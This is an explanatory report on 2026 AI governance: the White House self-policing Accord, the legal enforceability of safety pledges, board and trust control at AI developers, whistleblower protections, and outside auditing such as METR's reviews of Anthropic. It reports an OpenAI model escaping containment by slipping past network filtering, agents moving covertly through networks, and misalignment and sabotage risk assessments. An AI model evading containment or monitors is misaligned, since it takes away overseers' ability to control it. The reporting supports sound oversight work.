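The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump signed the Accord along with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to it.

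| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | No |
| Meta | 67% | C− | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Did not sign in 2023 | D | Yes |

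The Accord added xAI, which has one of the weaker frameworks and made no commitments to the White House in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon made commitments that year but have not made the new ones. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories were already taking some of the Accord's measures in some form, or had previously committed to them.

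The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the fourth layer is weaker. Companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

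### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties, so a company that misses a date faces criticism at most. The December dates make criticism easier because anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding.

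The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, then receive the first findings a year later, after releasing several models. The auditor will also start before the company must have minimum standards in place, and the company can write those standards to suit its existing controls. The audit's value will depend on who the auditor is, what it can inspect and who pays it. The auditor's report goes to the company's board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it.

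The companies and the White House also did not name anyone to check compliance. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force is the closest thing the Accord has to a monitor, but the December commitments give it no right to inspect a company, see an audit or punish a missed deadline.

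### How a promise can become legally binding

American law has several ways to hold companies to what they say, though none was designed for AI safety. The most direct is consumer protection law, which lets the FTC act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

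Promises about the future are harder to enforce. The FTC would need to show that the company never meant to keep its promise, or that it continued to advertise the promise after it stopped keeping it. A company that openly replaces its framework has probably not deceived anyone about what it will do next. The FTC would also have to show that a pledge about biological weapons matters to someone choosing a chatbot. Broad phrases such as the Accord's "robust internal controls" are also difficult to prove false.

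Facebook's case shows that a regulator can enforce a company's own promises, but slowly. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. The company paid no fine but accepted a binding order that the FTC could enforce with heavy penalties. When the FTC found that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay 5 billion dollars.

The FTC probably would not bring such a case over the Accord. Its chairman helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in June the president can dismiss him at will. Duball notes that Trump omitted the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without the president's approval.

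Securities law protects investors from false statements that would matter to a decision to buy or sell shares, which can include statements about safety. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that, after a fatal crash of a 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for selling shares to the public. If one of them falsely told investors that it had met the Accord's deadlines, it could face a similar case.

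This route also has gaps. American courts often dismiss general statements about a company's high standards as "puffery", too vague for an investor to rely on. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who read that warning would struggle to claim surprise. Any compensation would go to shareholders rather than to the people a model had harmed.

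A public pledge is not usually a contract, because the company has not exchanged it for anything. A customer can make a pledge binding by writing it into its contract with the developer, as a hospital could with NIST's framework. Because developers revise their safety frameworks, the contract would need to specify the version in force at signing and let the customer leave if the developer weakens that framework. Many customers are too small to obtain such terms, because there are only a few frontier developers.

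Writing a promise into statute gives it the firmest legal basis. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law can also encourage vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise only to "consider" a pause. Legislators can avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain.

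People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer even if the developer has not broken a voluntary commitment. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a California law against unauthorised access to computers. If the claim succeeds, existing law may do more to make developers contain their models than any pledge they have signed.

### The case for voluntary measures

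Supporters of voluntary measures have a good argument that they are faster than legislation. Zuckerberg and the White House took about a week to go from an idea to a signed text, and nine more weeks to agree on dates. EU legislators spent three years on the AI Act and have since postponed parts of it. Developers also know things that legislators do not, such as which tests reveal dangerous abilities and which safeguards fail. Voluntary measures let companies try different methods and apply one approach in several countries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

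The strongest argument for voluntary commitments is that they can prepare the way for law. When one company publishes its thresholds or hires an outside evaluator, others find it harder to claim that this is impossible. For example, a few companies wrote safety frameworks, more promised them in Seoul, and two jurisdictions then required them. The Accord could follow the same path, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

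Companies have a much weaker record on restraint. They have published documents, joined forums and run tests, but when keeping a promise would have meant waiting while a rival moved ahead, Anthropic dropped the promise and OpenAI added an exception to its own. Companies would find it easier to wait if their rivals had to wait too, but voluntary measures can't guarantee that. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing because the consequences of incidents will grow as models improve.

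Voluntary commitments can also take the place of the laws they are supposed to prepare for. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The Accord's supporters already disagree about its purpose. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called it a start, while Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety. The 2023 commitments were also meant as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

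## Boards, trusts and whistleblowers inside AI companies

When a developer is about to break a safety promise, its directors and employees are usually the first who could object. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, set executives' pay, hire lawyers to investigate, and make their approval a condition of releasing a model. But they work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. At several developers, a founder can replace them.

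### How a founder can outvote a board

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors. Under Delaware law, which governs most of the large developers, whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason. Many technology founders keep a majority through shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares and only those 13 carry ten votes, the founder has 130 of 217 votes, or 60 percent. Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them and get his job back.

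According to recent annual reports from Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of its votes. Elon Musk held nearly four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX before it took over his AI company, xAI, in 2026. The board committees that these companies promised under the White House Accord will work under the same founders.

A founder with voting control can ignore investors who want faster returns, which would help if the founder wanted to delay a risky model, but can also ignore directors who want a delay. Shareholders can sue directors who make no real effort to monitor the main dangers of a business. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021, but insurers paid, and the settlement came more than two years after the second crash.

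### Who appoints the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Both also let a separate body choose directors.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of the board. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues.

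The committee normally becomes involved late. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. When the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The undertakings gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general must receive advance notice of major governance changes and can go to court over a broken undertaking, which gives OpenAI's structure an outside enforcer that the other developers' boards lack.

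Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, and they choose their own successors. From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

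Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, proposes a share structure that shifts more power to the founders. The structure has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). One special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust, which would gain control only once enough founders had left.

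The Trust has no direct power over models. Anthropic describes the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, so trustees who thought a model dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The Trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped most of its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Recent appointments fit that description, since they include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

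| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can override that choice | Who inside can halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Nobody inside; attorneys general can sue over the undertakings | Executives, the board and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic (proposed) | The Trust, for most seats | Founders and employees voting together | Executives and the board |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes | Nobody, if Page and Brin agree | Executives and the board |
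| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding about 60 percent of the votes | Nobody | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Nobody | Musk, or a board he can replace |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Their legal position was strong because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, its directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out. Even so, within five days Altman had a deal to return.

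Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Many had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

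The directors also weakened their position by giving the staff no specific examples of what Altman had done. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the directors had presented such evidence at once, more employees might have supported them. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

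The safety committee's power to block a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because delaying one model does not threaten everybody's job. But employees and investors now own most of OpenAI, and a long delay could cost them far more than it would have in 2023. Employees could pressure the board then because OpenAI needed them. If AI did more of their work, they would have less influence, whether good or bad.

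### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has moved some decisions from its chief executive to an Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its social networks and what it leaves up. Meta chose many of the first members, but the 21-member board now recruits its own. A founding member, writing in Just Security, maintains that relying on Meta's funding has not compromised the board's independence.

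The board's binding rulings cover only individual posts, usually after any harm has occurred, and it has no authority over how Meta trains its models or when it releases them. The essayist publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation, but the board could not reverse that policy. She would finance the board through an industry-wide fund so that it no longer depends on one company.

An AI board similar to Meta's Oversight Board could publish its reasons and would not need the chief executive's approval for each decision. But Meta's experience is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey such a board, because restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model could cost billions of dollars. A company that created the board voluntarily might also withdraw from it.

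### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

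OpenAI had introduced stricter rules only a month earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that staff had to pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. They may have believed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If they did not, they missed the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot attributes the decision to the company without naming the executive or committee responsible. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, but OpenAI later said the pause began on the 20th. Condon may have given the date of the announcement rather than the decision, but an outsider would need the company's computing logs to be sure.

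OpenAI had already withheld logs of earlier incidents from a member of Congress, according to Casar (2026), the congressman who requested them. It also decided for itself when to end the pause, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Outside assessors began working inside the company in November, too late to observe the pause.

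Still, an outside regulator would have struggled to act as quickly. It would probably have relied on OpenAI to report the escape, and would then have needed evidence and legal grounds for an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A company's order can also halt training and internal research, which the EU AI Act may not cover, and it applies in every country where the company operates.

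This speed is useless if staff decide not to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

### What happened to employees' warnings

Employees can notice a problem before it appears in any document that a regulator could request. Before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives ignored the warnings and put the release schedule first, and the employees told the New York Times that OpenAI added no further security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the Times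 report.

Other employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and directors about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to five people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

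OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. In August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. These accounts rely largely on unnamed employees, and a large company always receives some warnings that prove wrong. But the Times saw the emails, and the break-in showed that the people who wrote them were right to worry about the tests.

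Warning the board can also put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo to OpenAI's board saying that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. The company denied that the memo was the reason and had reportedly accused him of leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI has since split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives an argument for the change, which is that colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. However, assessors who report to product managers may find it harder to recommend a delay.

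### Reporting a danger in California

California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers that took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers. Suppose an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities discovers that they are running without adequate monitoring. The engineer would need to work through these steps:

1. Check that the law covers the job. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or an outside contractor does not qualify.
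2. Establish reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. Choose a recipient. The engineer can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.
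4. Use the anonymous internal channel, if preferred. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have one. They must update the person who made the report every month, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter.
5. Sue if the company retaliates. If the engineer shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

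SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to prevent these disclosures. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

The quarterly reports to directors could stop executives from hiding a warning from the board, but the law does not require anyone to act on the warning. The law also doesn't list journalists as recipients, so OpenAI employees who spoke to the Times could not rely on it to protect them for that conversation. A separate California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct to the government or a manager.

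### The European reporting channel

In the EU, workers can report breaches of the AI Act to their employer, a national authority or the AI Office, which runs an encrypted channel that accepts anonymous reports. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If they suffer retaliation, the employer must justify its actions.

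Under the directive, national authorities generally have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell a whistleblower what they have done. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it covers breaches of law, so a worker who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule may have better protection in California.

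An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but European employment protections may not stop a Californian employer from firing them. SB 53 may not help either, because its list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators.

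## Outside auditors of AI developers

An outside audit is an examination of a developer's conduct or models by another organisation. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor. There is no established profession of AI auditors, so they will have to choose among security firms, consultancies, accountants and nonprofits that test models. METR, one of these nonprofits, has more experience than most. It has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times since October 2025.

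### Three jobs for an auditor

Take a typical rule from a safety framework, which requires extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor could do any of three jobs:

1. Test the model: measure how much it helps people with the dangerous task.
2. Check compliance: find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised, read the results honestly and switched on the safeguards before release.
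3. Judge the policy: decide whether help to novices is the right trigger, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

Auditors can assess whether a developer's model is safe, whether the developer follows its safety policy, and whether that policy is adequate. A model might be harmless even though its developer skipped half the tests, and a developer might faithfully follow a policy that is too weak. Judging the policy is the hardest of the three because the auditor needs a standard from outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few requirements for what it contains. It recommends that auditors use non-public information to verify a company's claims and to compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice.

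### METR's review of Anthropic, stage by stage

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic engaged METR to review that part of the report. METR published its conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

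The scope was one section of the report, so it left out the dangers covered in other sections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report's most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' chats without the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of gap "portfolio blindness". An auditor could have tested Anthropic's public product in those months, correctly found that the filters worked, and missed a riskier use of the same models.

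Nobody has defined an acceptable level of misalignment risk, so METR had only Anthropic's own argument as a standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument in eight claims. The main ones are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. METR had to decide whether the evidence supported these claims and the overall rating.

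The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not inspect training records or interview staff. METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic shared other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview employees.

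METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. This makes the agreement less reassuring, because limited capability is the one protection that will certainly weaken as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

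Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the safeguards too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

Anthropic then had a right of reply and commented on a draft. In response, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method but did not change any conclusions. Earlier, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see whether the company changed its evidence or only persuaded the auditor to change its view.

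Publication was the weakest stage of the October review. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR disclosed these terms. But a veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the auditor knows that harsh wording may lead the company to block publication. If companies have vetoed other reviews, the public may not know that those reviews exist.

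The last stage is follow-up. METR could neither order Anthropic to improve its monitoring nor set a date for a second inspection. Financial auditors cannot order a company to change its practices either, but investors and regulators act on their opinions. No American authority has a duty to act on METR's opinions.

### Employee-like access

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much better terms for later work. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team roughly the access its own employees have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

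Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that material was removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it. The first results under this arrangement came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

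Anthropic's public report estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Both versions were accurate, but the private one would leave readers less reassured.

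The public cannot check METR's reasoning in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and it lists the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, though withholding them also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

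Preparing for an auditor can reveal problems before the auditor has read anything. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that its July search for break-ins had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

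### METR's funding and its ties to developers

METR is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. It therefore avoids the most obvious conflict of interest and meets Anthropic's criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

But METR cannot do this work without access, and the developers decide whether to grant it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably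 require it to recuse itself.

Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot remove its supervisors. The argument about independence is less conclusive, because METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. Outsiders still cannot tell whether METR would have been harsher if it had fewer friends at the company.

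Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture therefore earns money when Claude sells well, which gives it a reason to find Claude safe.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without permission. The companies could not veto the joint report, but METR said it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

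### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion is more credible when the auditor relies less on unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week test from a permanent inspection.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Anything the company hides, and gaps between documents and practice |
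| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy work and cherry-picked test results | Systems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety communications | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, and tampering with hardware or monitoring |
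| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is the largest, because the auditor stops assuming that the company is honest. To find a secret training run, for example, the auditor would compare the work the company's chips could have done with the work recorded in its logs. If the logs accounted for only 90 percent of the capacity, the rest might be idle time, poor record-keeping or an undisclosed model. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must also pay the auditor.

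Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year, but only if large investments began soon. They count METR's October 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1. The October 2026 review was more limited, relying on a single document. The embedded team's access resembles AAL-2.

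The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company, who could gain work or influence if auditing spreads, which is a reason to test the proposal against evidence from other industries.

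An auditor's conclusion at any level can become outdated, because a company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of those conditions change. It proposes reviewing matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, examining training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring a model's behaviour automatically.

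### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor has a reason to please the company that chooses and pays it. A contract can guarantee the fee whatever the auditor finds, but the auditor may still expect to lose next year's work if its report is harsh. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must have their pollution audited every year.

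Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed three things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
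- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, chosen at random, without telling the auditor in advance.

In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the second measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

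Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The experiment cannot show how much each reform contributed, because the plants got all the reforms at once.

### What carries over to AI

Professional reputation did not keep auditors honest when their clients could replace them, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI. Nothing about AI weakens the pressure to please clients, and a developer has far more money at stake than a textile factory.

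Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Airborne particles have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, so a second team could show within days that a reading was false. But two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Repeated checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or whether the audited model is the one on sale.

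Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random. Only a few companies build frontier models, and choosing at random among two or three qualified auditors would do little to weaken their ties to those companies. Finally, the plants feared a regulator that could shut them down. An honest report on an AI developer would have less effect in the United States, where no regulator has comparable powers over frontier models.

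### Enron and the auditors of the auditors

American financial auditing failed in a similar way on a much larger scale. Enron, an energy company, hid its debts for years and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. Andersen therefore risked losing both its audit fees and this other income if it challenged Enron's accounts.

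Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and moved the power to hire and dismiss the auditor from executives to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing. A levy paid mainly by listed companies funds the board.

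Under the act, companies still pay the firms that audit them, and inspectors still find poor work. In 2023 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it examined, though it deliberately picks many risky ones. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after former PCAOB employees gave it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

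The board is also exposed to politics, since the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and can remove them. Its chair left in 2025 at the commission's request. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its members, and giving many seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for one government to control the new board, but seats could stay empty if those governments disagreed about AI.

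### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The main remedies change different parts of the relationship between a developer and its auditor.

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from a list | The developer | Licensed auditors still compete for clients |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body | Usually the developer | It needs a pool of qualified auditors |
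| Pooled fees | The developer or a public body | All developers, through a levy | It does little if the developer still chooses |
| Ban on consulting | The developer | The developer | The audit fee is still at stake |
| Government-run assessment | Nobody, since officials do the work | Taxpayers or a levy | Politicians control staff and money |

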